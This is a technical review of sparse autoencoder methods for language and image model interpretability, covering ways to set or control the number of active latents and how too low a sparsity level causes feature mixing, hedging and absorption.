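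BatchTopK is the simplest way to let the number of active latents vary between inputs. On GPT-2 Small, one BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of each text, whose activation carries little information. At the same average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both language models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. They did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

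In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) set $k$ from an estimate of how complex the text is. GPT-4.1-mini rated passages from 0 to 10 on aspects such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas, and a linear probe learned to predict the rating from the language model's activation at the last token. A smooth curve converts the predicted rating into a $k$ between 20 and 320. They trained the probe first, then the SAE with the probe frozen, and finally both together.

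Yao and colleagues report lower reconstruction error for AdaptiveK than for seven other designs at equal sparsity. But each difficulty rating describes a whole passage, and a difficult passage can contain tokens that need few latents. They avoided this problem in training by using only the last token of each of 250,000 passages. The probe that predicts the ratings is also imprecise. In Pythia-70M, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings and a typical error of 1.4 points. AdaptiveK's loss also includes a small L1 penalty, so the method doesn't rely on a budget alone.

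*SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns a $k$ for each input and uses a soft penalty to keep the average near a budget.

### A budget on the total instead of the count

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, presented at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, use neither $k$ nor a penalty. Their SAE compares the activation with every vector in the dictionary, as the attention mechanism of a language model compares tokens, and turns the resulting scores $s_i$ into latents with a function called sparsemax:

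$$z_i = \max(0,\ s_i - \tau)$$

For each input, sparsemax chooses the threshold τ that makes the latents add up to 1. Scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a τ of 0.57 and latents of 0.43, 0.33, 0.23 and 0. Scores of 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 give a τ of 0.5 and latents of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Sparsemax therefore activates more latents when several top scores are similar than when one score dominates.

L1 is fixed at exactly 1, while L0 can vary. The formula has the same form as the solution under an L1 penalty, with τ in place of λ/2. The number of active latents depends on the scale of the scores. For example, multiplying the first set by ten leaves one latent active instead of three. The SAE learns this scale by minimising reconstruction error, so its L0 depends on what helps reconstruction under this budget and may not match the number of features present.

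The new SAE's reported reconstruction errors are very low. For GPT-2 Small with 3,072 latents, its normalised error was 0.005, against 0.014 for both TopK and BatchTopK. However, the comparison is not at equal sparsity, because TopK and BatchTopK used a $k$ of 32 while the new SAE's L0 was not fixed in advance. TopK's error also went from 0.014 to 0.059, 0.010 and then 0.055 as the dictionary repeatedly doubled in size, which casts some doubt on how well the baselines were trained.

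Wang and colleagues also suggest using the learned L0 to choose $k$ for other SAEs. On ImageNet photographs, their SAE used an average of 24 latents, so they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with a $k$ of 24 instead of 32. They had an image model classify pictures of food from reconstructions that used some or all of the latents. With 50 latents per class, TopK's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 66.8%, but with all latents it fell from 55.0% to 47.7%. BatchTopK improved in all five tests, usually by about a percentage point or less. These results modestly support 24 over 32, but they cover only one dataset and no other values of $k$.

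### One dictionary for many budgets

A different reply leaves $k$ open until after training. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, introduced HierarchicalTopK, which averages the reconstruction error over every budget up to a maximum $K$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

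Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ largest latents. On the first input in the four-latent example, the errors are 26 with one latent, 10 with two, 1 with three and 0 with four. The loss for ordinary TopK with $k = 3$ would include only the error of 1. The HierarchicalTopK loss includes all of these errors, so it more strongly favors making the largest latents useful without the rest.

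The main test used SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B with a billion tokens of text. One HierarchicalTopK SAE with a maximum budget of $k = 128$ matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for budgets of 32, 64 and 128. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs did worse when their budget changed after training. Reducing $k$ from 128 left many of their latents active less than once in 100,000 tokens, while HierarchicalTopK kept more of its latents in use.

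It also scored about equally well on an automated interpretability test at budgets of 32 and 128, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained with the larger budget. The extra computation is negligible. A training step took 10.1 milliseconds, compared with 10.5 for the original TopK code. Computing the error at only every eighth budget worked just as well.

With HierarchicalTopK, changing $k$ does not require a new training run, so several values of L0 can be compared using the same dictionary. The method does not determine how many latents a given input needs, and someone still has to choose $k$ before using the SAE.

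### Adding a penalty to a budget

TopK limits how many latents stay active but does not penalise the values it discards. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested two penalties that act before the selection. One is an L1 penalty on only the latents that TopK discards. On the first input in the four-latent example, with $k = 2$, it would penalise the 3 and the 1 but not the 6 and the 4. This discourages latents from responding weakly to inputs where they are not needed, without shrinking the activations used for reconstruction.

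The other penalty is the ratio of L1 to L2, where L2 is the square root of the sum of squared activations. The square of this ratio is an effective number of active latents. It is 3.2 for activations of 6, 4, 3 and 1, compared with 4 for four equal activations and 1 for a single active latent. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours uneven activations without favouring small ones.

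Both penalties skip any latent that falls below the cutoff on every input in the batch. Such a latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a penalty would only push it further down. In one SAE with 8,192 latents, removing this exception increased the number of dead latents from 25 to 933.

The experiments used the outputs of three image models on two photograph collections, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128 and three seeds for each of the 18 combinations. The main measure, monosemanticity, is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. The table shows the results on ImageNet with $k$ = 64. $R^2$ is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

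| Image model | Measure | TopK alone | With L1 on unselected latents | With L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP | $R^2$ | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2 | $R^2$ | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Supervised ViT | Monosemanticity | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| Supervised ViT | $R^2$ | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.824 |

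The penalty on unselected latents raised monosemanticity in all 18 combinations, by between 0.008 and 0.128, and changed $R^2$ by at most 0.005. The ratio penalty raised monosemanticity in 16 combinations and improved $R^2$ in all 18. Most of the gains are much larger than the differences between seeds, which were usually about 0.001 to 0.003.

The researchers chose each λ for its monosemanticity on separate validation images, so a second measure is useful. They also measured what share of the images that activated a latent belonged to its most common class. With the supervised model and $k$ at 32, the penalty on unselected latents raised this share from 24% to 38%, and the share rose in all nine ImageNet combinations.

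Although the SAEs in each comparison had the same $k$, dictionary size and training data, their latents responded to noticeably different sets of images, so L0 alone does not determine what an SAE learns. In one setting, Jacquier and colleagues also tried an ordinary L1 penalty, which also penalized the selected latents. As λ rose, reconstruction got worse much faster than with the restricted penalty, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower level.

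Adding a penalty reintroduces a coefficient, λ, that has to be tuned. The chosen λ ranged from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the penalty on unselected latents and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the ratio penalty. A poor choice does less harm than in an ordinary penalised SAE, because $k$ still fixes L0 and monosemanticity improved over a broad range of λ. The tests covered only image models, so it is not yet clear whether latents for language models would benefit as much.

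## Holding a sparse autoencoder at a target sparsity during training

Researchers can choose an SAE's L0 in advance even when the loss includes a sparsity term. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 SAEs on three language models. The researchers wanted SAEs at six levels of L0 between 50 and 820. For the JumpReLU SAEs, they set each level as a target in the training settings. The L1 and gated SAEs had no such setting, so they trained each design with six penalty coefficients to cover the range.

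A sparse autoencoder can be trained toward a target sparsity by penalizing the squared distance from the target, adjusting λ with a controller, or enforcing an explicit constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. These methods are closely related, and control theory helps show where they differ.

### A squared penalty around the target

McDougall and colleagues trained the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 with the loss

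$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,(\text{L0} - L^*)^2$$

where $L^*$ is the target L0. Besides the SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150 at four selected layers, the release has SAEs with targets of 10 and 100 at every layer. Models that span several layers have targets of 50 and 150.

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, square the relative distance instead:

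$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \left(\frac{\text{L0}}{L^*} - 1\right)^2$$

Under an ordinary L0 penalty, each additional active latent adds λ to the sparsity term. Here the change per latent is the derivative of the squared term, which is zero at the target and grows in magnitude with the distance from it. Below the target the derivative is negative, so activating more latents reduces the sparsity term.

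This is proportional control, so L0 has to stay off target to keep the price above zero. Training settles where the price equals the reduction in reconstruction error from one more latent. Suppose that the target is 50, λ is 1, and an extra latent reduces the error by 0.001. With the relative penalty, the resting point satisfies

$$\frac{2\,(\text{L0} - 50)}{50^2} = 0.001$$

which gives an L0 of 51.25. The table compares the two losses, assuming that the error reduction stays at 0.001.

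| Sparsity term | Price per latent | Resting L0, λ = 1 | Resting L0, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | $4\lambda(\text{L0} - L^*)/L^*$ | 50.01 | 50.13 |
| Rational SAE | $2\lambda(\text{L0} - L^*)/L^{*2}$ | 51.25 | 62.5 |

McDougall and colleagues say the factor $2/L^*$ is meant to make the pressure roughly equal to that of an ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. With the formula as printed, the derivative of the penalty with respect to L0 at that point is 4λ, four times that of the ordinary penalty.

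A larger λ brings L0 closer to the target but makes the marginal penalty (the loss added per unit increase in L0) noisier. If the average L0 of a batch varies by about 0.5 by chance, as in the earlier estimate for 4,096 activations, the marginal penalty in the second row varies by 0.0004 when λ is 1, which is 40% of the value needed. Raising λ to 10 would shrink the offset from 1.25 to 0.125, but the marginal penalty would then vary by four times its average and would often be negative. These fluctuations largely cancel over many batches, but they make the gradients noisier.

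The effect of the squared penalty also depends on whether L0 is averaged over a batch or measured on a single input. Yin and colleagues use the batch average, so an additional active latent changes the penalty equally on every input. The Gemma Scope 2 formula, as printed, uses the L0 of a single input. Applied that way with a target of 50, the penalty rises at a rate of 1.6λ per additional latent on an input with 70 active latents and falls at the same rate on an input with 30. The average of such a penalty equals the squared difference between the mean L0 and the target, plus the variance of L0 between inputs. It would therefore push a JumpReLU SAE some way towards the fixed L0 of TopK.

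### Other parts of the Gemma Scope 2 recipe

McDougall and colleagues rescale each layer's activations to an average squared length of 1, because the raw sizes vary by orders of magnitude. They raise λ from zero over the first 50,000 steps, so training enforces the target only weakly at first.

For models that span several layers, the target also changes during training. These models start with latents copied from single-layer SAEs, and the combined L0 of those latents exceeds the final target. The target therefore starts at this combined L0 and falls to its final value over 50,000 steps, which keeps the deviation from the target, and therefore the penalty, from being very large at the start. Zhang and colleagues used a moving target for the same purpose in safe reinforcement learning.

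A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often. This penalty is easy to add to a JumpReLU SAE because a latent's frequency is its contribution to the average L0. With a strong version of the penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. Two SAEs with the same target L0 can therefore differ in how they spread activity across their latents.

### Correcting the target between runs

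The Rational SAE starts from a trained SAE, which Yin and colleagues call the teacher. It replaces the teacher's fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds only 20 parameters. It then trains all the weights for another 10,000 steps while the squared penalty, with λ set to 1, holds L0 near the teacher's.

L0 has no useful gradient, so the squared penalty is applied to a smooth count in which each latent contributes between 0 and 1. This count can be on target when L0 is not. For SAEs that began as ReLU SAEs, a latent with a value of 0.003 contributes 0.95. For those that began as JumpReLU or TopK SAEs, many inactive latents were close enough to zero to contribute as well. The smooth count was then between 190 and 209 when the real L0 was 160, which made the SAEs too sparse early in training. Yin and colleagues switched to a count based on how far each latent's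 input is above the point where it turns on. In one run, that count was on target while almost every latent was active, because the polynomial had become positive again for strongly negative inputs. They added another penalty to prevent this.

After training, Yin and colleagues measure the real L0. If it differs from the teacher's L0 by more than 1%, they multiply the target by the ratio of the teacher's L0 to the measured L0 and train again, up to three times. In the example with a resting point of 51.25, the new target would be 48.78, and training would settle at 49.97. This amounts to integral control with one update per training run. Retraining is practical because one run takes at most about 25 minutes.

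The final SAEs had at most 1% more active latents than their teachers, but some had up to 5% fewer. A proportional offset would leave too many active latents, so it cannot explain the SAEs that had too few. Errors in the smooth count may have caused the shortfall. Another possible cause is that, for two of the three language models, Yin and colleagues trained on one collection of text and measured L0 on another.

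In all eight main comparisons, the Rational SAE had a lower reconstruction error than its teacher at nearly the same L0. The target penalty contributed little to this improvement. For a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M with an L0 of 122, further training with the new loss but a frozen activation function reduced the error from 2.60 to 2.54. Training the activation function as well reduced it to 1.69. Classifiers trained on the latents were almost equally accurate in the one SAE tested (93.71% against 93.69%), so the lower error is not evidence of better features.

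### A coefficient that follows L0

Adjusting λ itself, as integral control does, removes the offset. *SynthSAEBench* uses such a controller for its L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, which have to match BatchTopK SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45. The controller multiplies a starting coefficient λ by a factor $m$ and updates $m$ after every batch:

1. It smooths the batch's average L0, $\ell_t$, with $\bar{\ell}_t = 0.99\,\bar{\ell}_{t-1} + 0.01\,\ell_t$. The result reflects roughly the last 100 batches.
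2. It smooths the rate of change in the same way, with $r_t = 0.95\,r_{t-1} + 0.05\,(\bar{\ell}_t - \bar{\ell}_{t-1})$.
3. It sets a gain $g$. If L0 is moving towards the target, so that $\bar{\ell}_t - L^*$ and $r_t$ have opposite signs, $g$ is 0.01. Otherwise $g$ is 1.
4. It computes a step size that cannot exceed 0.0003:

$$\Delta = 0.0003\; g\, \tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{\ell}_t - L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

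5. It multiplies $m$ by $1 + \Delta$ if L0 is above the target and by $1 - \Delta$ if it is below.
6. It keeps $m$ between 0.01 and 100.

With a target of 25 and a smoothed L0 of 30, the tanh is 0.96, so $m$ rises by 0.029% per step. At an L0 of 26, it rises by 0.011%. Doubling λ takes about 2,300 steps at the maximum rate and about 6,100 at an L0 of 26, so λ can double many times in a full run of about 195,000 steps. When L0 is already moving towards the target, however, doubling λ would take at least 231,000 steps, so the controller holds λ nearly constant.

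Each step changes $m$ by a percentage, so the logarithm of $m$ is a running sum of past deviations, with the tanh limiting the influence of large ones. This is integral control applied to log λ. Like the percentage rule of Aloradi and colleagues, it works for coefficients of very different sizes, but the limits on $m$ mean the starting coefficient must be within a factor of 100 of the right one.

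*SynthSAEBench* calls the method a "rate-dampened integral controller". The rate of change only affects how fast the integral moves, whereas the derivative term in a PID controller adds to λ directly. The spring model from safe reinforcement learning shows why this helps. In the earlier example, plain integral control oscillated indefinitely. If the gain falls to a hundredth of its normal value whenever the violation is shrinking, the first peak is still 10, but the next swings reach only 1 and then 0.1. However, the return from each peak takes about 157 steps instead of 16.

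For JumpReLU SAEs, the controller adjusts the coefficient λ from the first step. For L1 SAEs, λ rises linearly for the first third of training, about 65,000 steps, before the controller takes over. The learning rate for both falls to zero over the final third. L0 then responds less and less to changes in λ, so if it is still far from the target at that point, the controller may not be able to bring it there.

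### A rule that uses only the sign

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, adjust λ with a simpler rule. Their SAE represents a whole step in a model's written reasoning, such as one line of a calculation, instead of a single token. A small language model encodes the step, and another rebuilds its text from the latents and the preceding steps. At the end of each window of training steps, the update is

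$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,\big(1 + 0.01\,\text{sign}(\bar{S} - \tau)\big)$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average sparsity measure over the window and τ is its target. Upper and lower bounds on λ prevent extreme values.

The rule changes λ by 1% every window, however far L0 is from the target, so doubling λ takes 70 windows. This too is integral control of log λ, but it adds up only the signs of the deviations, so λ never quite settles. The rule also doesn't slow down as L0 approaches the target, so it can overshoot like any plain integral controller. A 1% ripple in λ is probably harmless, and the rule needs almost no tuning.

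The more important difference is that $S$ is L1, not L0. Yang and colleagues set τ to 10 for SAEs built on two language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On grade-school mathematics problems, an average of 29% of the latents were active in the Qwen SAE and 16% in the Llama SAE. The same target therefore did not determine the number of active latents, just as the fixed L1 of sparsemax does not.

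Yang and colleagues used an automated method to predict from the text when each latent would be active, and the predictions were much less accurate at lower targets. On the same mathematics problems, the predictions for the Qwen SAE had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79 with a target of 10, 61 with a target of 5, and 53 with a target of 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lower targets forced several concepts into one latent.

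### Solving the constrained problem directly

A coefficient that moves until L0 reaches its target is already a Lagrange multiplier in all but name. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, start from the constrained problem explicitly. Their autoencoder takes the difference between a language model's activations for two texts, such as an English word and its French translation. The idea is that two texts usually differ in only a few concepts, even if each contains many. In theory, training solves

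$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - \hat{\delta} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\text{L0}] \le \beta$$

where δ is the difference and $\hat{\delta}$ its reconstruction.

The proof assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, that the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, and that the pairs of texts vary enough for each concept to change without the others. Under these assumptions, if β equals the true average number of changed concepts, any solution recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. This is because a perfect reconstruction is possible within the constraint, so every solution must achieve one, and a perfect reconstruction that mixed concepts would need more active latents on average than the constraint allows. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing the right β, which nobody knows for a real model.

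In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace L0 with L1, limiting the average absolute value of the latents, and divide the reconstruction error by the squared length of δ. The encoder has no ReLU, so latents can be negative and will rarely be exactly zero. To stop the autoencoder from meeting the limit by shrinking the latents, they normalise the latents to a common scale and hold the decoder directions at length 1. On that scale, if a fraction $f$ of the latents are equally active, with positive and negative values in balance, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{f}$. A β of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the latents being active, and a β of 0.2 to about 4%.

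The training code uses Cooper, a library for constrained optimisation by Gallego-Posada and Ramirez, who also worked on the pruning experiments. The optimiser for both the weights and the multiplier is ExtraAdam, a version of Adam that uses the previous gradient to look one step ahead before each update. Leaving aside Adam's own rescaling and momentum, the look-ahead changes the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,e_t + \eta\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

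where $e_t$ is the violation and η the step size. The last term is proportional control, with the same gain as the integral. That is little damping. In the spring model, the proportional gain had to be 20 times the integral gain to remove the oscillation, and in one of the pruning experiments by Sohrabi and colleagues it was 18,000 times as large. ExtraAdam also looks ahead when updating the weights, however, which adds some damping of its own.

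Joshi and colleagues prefer a constraint to an L1 penalty. Like Ramirez and colleagues, they argue that a limit can be chosen from domain knowledge or practical needs, and that it sets the sparsity more directly than a coefficient does. They add that separating the search for a good solution from the enforcement of sparsity can make convergence more stable, whereas an L1 penalty is not differentiable at zero and needs careful tuning.

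The kink at zero is a poor argument for using a constraint instead of a penalty, because the Lagrangian of an L1 constraint contains the same L1 term. The arguments about choosing and controlling the limit are better, but they apply less to L1 than to L0. Joshi and colleagues chose the limit β by training five seeds for each setting and taking the setting whose seeds agreed most closely, rather than using domain knowledge. This gave a β of 0.1 for one dataset and 0.2 for another. The method is sensible when the true number of concepts is unknown, but it requires a search, just as choosing a penalty weight does.

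The main metric was the mean correlation between latents and known concepts after matching them one to one, where 1 is a perfect score. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Pairs of texts | Sparse shift | TopK | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Two correlated changes of language | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
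| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The sparse shift autoencoder scored highest among the unsupervised methods on all eight datasets with Gemma and on seven of eight with Pythia-70M. The difference was sometimes smaller than the variation between runs, as on the refusal dataset.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of constraints alone. The sparse shift autoencoder also differs from the others in its encoder and normalisation, and according to its theory, much of the benefit comes from using differences between activations. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a fixed sparsity coefficient of one millionth, and the TopK SAE had a $k$ of 32 in every experiment, so the comparison was not designed to hold sparsity equal. Some datasets were also very small, with 100 to 200 pairs.

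A Lagrangian can also hold quality fixed and let sparsity vary, much as GECO does for variational autoencoders. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) minimises the number of active attention connections in a language model while holding its prediction loss at a chosen level. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the pressure towards sparsity rose slowly while the loss stayed at its limit. When the loss jumped at around 100,000 steps, the pressure fell automatically, which let the model recover. Two SAEs trained this way would not have the same L0.

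### Which parts of a PID controller each method has

*SPPID* (2026) describes PID control of a multiplier for optimisation problems in general, and also treats the proportional term as an added squared penalty. A squared penalty without a multiplier is therefore only the proportional part of a PID controller, while the controllers that adjust λ supply the integral part.

| Method | Quantity held | Proportional | Integral | Rate of change |
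|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | L0 | Yes | No | No |
| Rational SAE | Smooth count of active latents | Yes | Only between runs | No |
| *SynthSAEBench* | L0 | No | Yes, on log λ | Slows the integral |
| Step-level SAE | L1 | No | Yes, on log λ, sign only | No |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | L1 | Weak, from the look-ahead | Yes | No |
| PID Lagrangian | Cost, in safe reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Raises λ when the cost rises |

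None of the SAE methods has all three terms, and no published work appears to train an SAE with a PID Lagrangian method. *Closing the Loop* comes closest, but it applies PID control to an SAE after training, to steer a model that generates music. Its controller adjusts how strongly to change a latent at each step of the music. In a TopK SAE, small changes have no effect because the latent stays below the cutoff. The integral term builds up until the change is large enough to raise the latent above the cutoff.

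Combining the existing parts would be simple. If a trainer adds a multiplier μ to the relative squared penalty, the price of a latent becomes

$$\mu + \frac{2\lambda\,(\text{L0} - L^*)}{L^{*2}}$$

and μ rises or falls in proportion to L0 − $L^*$. In the example with a target of 50, μ would settle at 0.001 and L0 at exactly 50. The squared term would no longer have to supply the price at rest, so λ could be small enough to avoid much of the noise. *ConSA* already does this for attention, with a quadratic coefficient that can only grow, because gradient ascent raises it in proportion to the squared deviation. The proportional response therefore becomes stronger the longer the model misses its target.

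Whether this would produce better SAEs is untested. An integral term is enough to finish at the right L0 if it settles in time. A proportional term would mainly reduce overshoot, including the time L0 spends below the target. That could help if too low an L0 makes latents mix features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, and if the latents do not recover when L0 rises again.

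## How too low or too high a sparsity level changes the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both of these possibilities on synthetic data, where the features are known. They call the average number of features present in an input the *true L0*. They found that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, one latent's direction contains parts of several features, instead of the SAE keeping a correct dictionary and leaving out the weakest features on each input. This *feature mixing* occurs even when the SAE has a latent for every feature.

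### Two toy models

The smaller model has five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it fixes only the average number of active latents. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no components of one another. If feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative. If the features were uncorrelated, there was no mixing. Mixing grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Since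 training began at the correct solution and moved away from it, an unlucky starting point cannot explain these results.

Negative components could be common in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected. An L0 of 18 did less damage, with some latents mixing features but many still correct.

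### Why mixing lowers the reconstruction error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 to an SAE they built by hand from the 50 true directions and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88. Training therefore worked as intended, since the trained SAE's mixed dictionary reconstructs the data much better at that sparsity.

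At every L0 below 11, a plot of reconstruction quality against L0 would rank the correct dictionary below the trained one. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, even though its latents hardly resembled the features. This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs on such a plot and preferring whichever design reconstructs best at each L0.

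An example with two features shows where the advantage comes from. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses one feature entirely whenever both are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare this SAE with one whose first latent points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2.

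| Input | Share of inputs | Error, separate latents | Error, first latent mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on both kinds of input, but it avoids the large error on inputs with both features. Squared error penalises one large error more than several small ones, so the mixed dictionary has the lower loss.

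A second theorem covers any number of features. It assumes perpendicular features, a TopK SAE with no biases, and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, so that its direction is proportional to $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$. Consider the inputs on which latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ has missed the cut. If both features have strength 1, the error on such an input is

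$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

With no tilt the error is 1, and with a tilt of 0.1 it is 0.80. On an input with feature $i$ alone, the same tilt adds an error of only about 0.01. The benefit grows in proportion to ε and the harm in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always pays. For features of any strength, the slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is

$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\overline{m_i m_j}$$

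Here $P$ is the share of inputs on which this happens, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, and the bar marks an average over those inputs. The slope is negative, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

This theorem applies whenever some input has more than $k$ features, even if $k$ is not below the true L0. In the five-feature model, if the features were independent, about 32% of inputs would have more than two, so training would still favor mixing features in a TopK SAE with a $k$ of 2. BatchTopK avoids this because it can use more latents on some inputs than on others. The toy experiments used BatchTopK, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK as well. By their theorem, though, the right $k$ for TopK may be closer to the largest number of features in an input than to the average.

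### The theorem does not explain negative mixing

The average $\overline{m_i m_j}$ is always positive, because it covers only inputs on which both features are present, and strengths are always positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are therefore wrong to remark that correlation determines its sign and that this accounts for the negative components they saw with anti-correlated features. Anti-correlation makes inputs with both features rarer, which shrinks $P$, but it cannot reverse the slope. The theorem therefore predicts weak positive mixing for anti-correlated features, but the experiments showed negative mixing. It also predicts positive mixing for uncorrelated features, but the experiments showed none.

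The likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out but the trained SAEs have. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features of strength 1, and the latent learned feature 1. When the two features were independent and feature 2 was present on 20% of inputs, the latent ignored feature 2, but the bias contained 0.2 of it, so the SAE added the average amount of feature 2 to every reconstruction.

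Once the bias supplies an average, the latent only has to correct it. Suppose the latent is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The squared error is then lowest when the bias contains feature 2 at its rate among inputs without feature 1, and the latent adds feature 2's rate among inputs with feature 1 minus that rate. The table compares this simple prediction with the components that Chanin and colleagues observed.

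| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | Rate with feature 1 | Rate without | Predicted bias | Predicted component in the latent | Observed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Occurs only with feature 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of feature 1's |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
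| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

The same correction repairs the theorem. If the bias supplies an amount $b$ of feature $j$, the slope becomes

$$-2\,Q\;\overline{m_i\,(m_j - b)}$$

where $Q$ is the share of inputs on which latent $i$ is active and latent $j$ is not. The average now includes inputs without feature $j$, for which $m_j$ is zero. If feature $j$ is rarer than usual when latent $i$ is active, the average is negative, and the error falls when the latent takes on a negative component. If the features are independent and BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents, the average is zero and there is no pressure to mix.

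This explanation agrees with all three results from the five-feature model, but it was made after the fact. Training the same SAEs without biases would test it. If it is correct, the mixing should then be positive even for anti-correlated features.

### How mixing relates to hedging and absorption

The experiments with a single latent were about *feature hedging*, which occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. A latent then takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin and colleagues found a likely case in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link various kinds of file, including CSS style sheets. When they added a latent and continued training, the new latent learned to respond to the style sheet links. The "rel" latent lost a larger component along the new latent's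 direction than any other existing latent did, so it had apparently been representing part of the CSS feature as well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing of features at low L0 as a form of hedging. An SAE cannot represent every feature separately if it has too few latents or if too few of them can be active at once.

*Feature absorption* is a different problem, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because more specific latents represent the general feature there. For example, a latent for American cities might not fire on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. If the New York latent's direction contains both "American city" and "New York", the SAE can reconstruct the activation with one active latent instead of two. This lowers L0 without worsening the reconstruction, so training for sparsity encourages absorption.

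| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure to be sparse |
| Which features have latents | Only one of the two | Both |
| Visible effect | A latent contains part of another feature | A general latent fails to fire on specific cases |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One occurs only when the other does |

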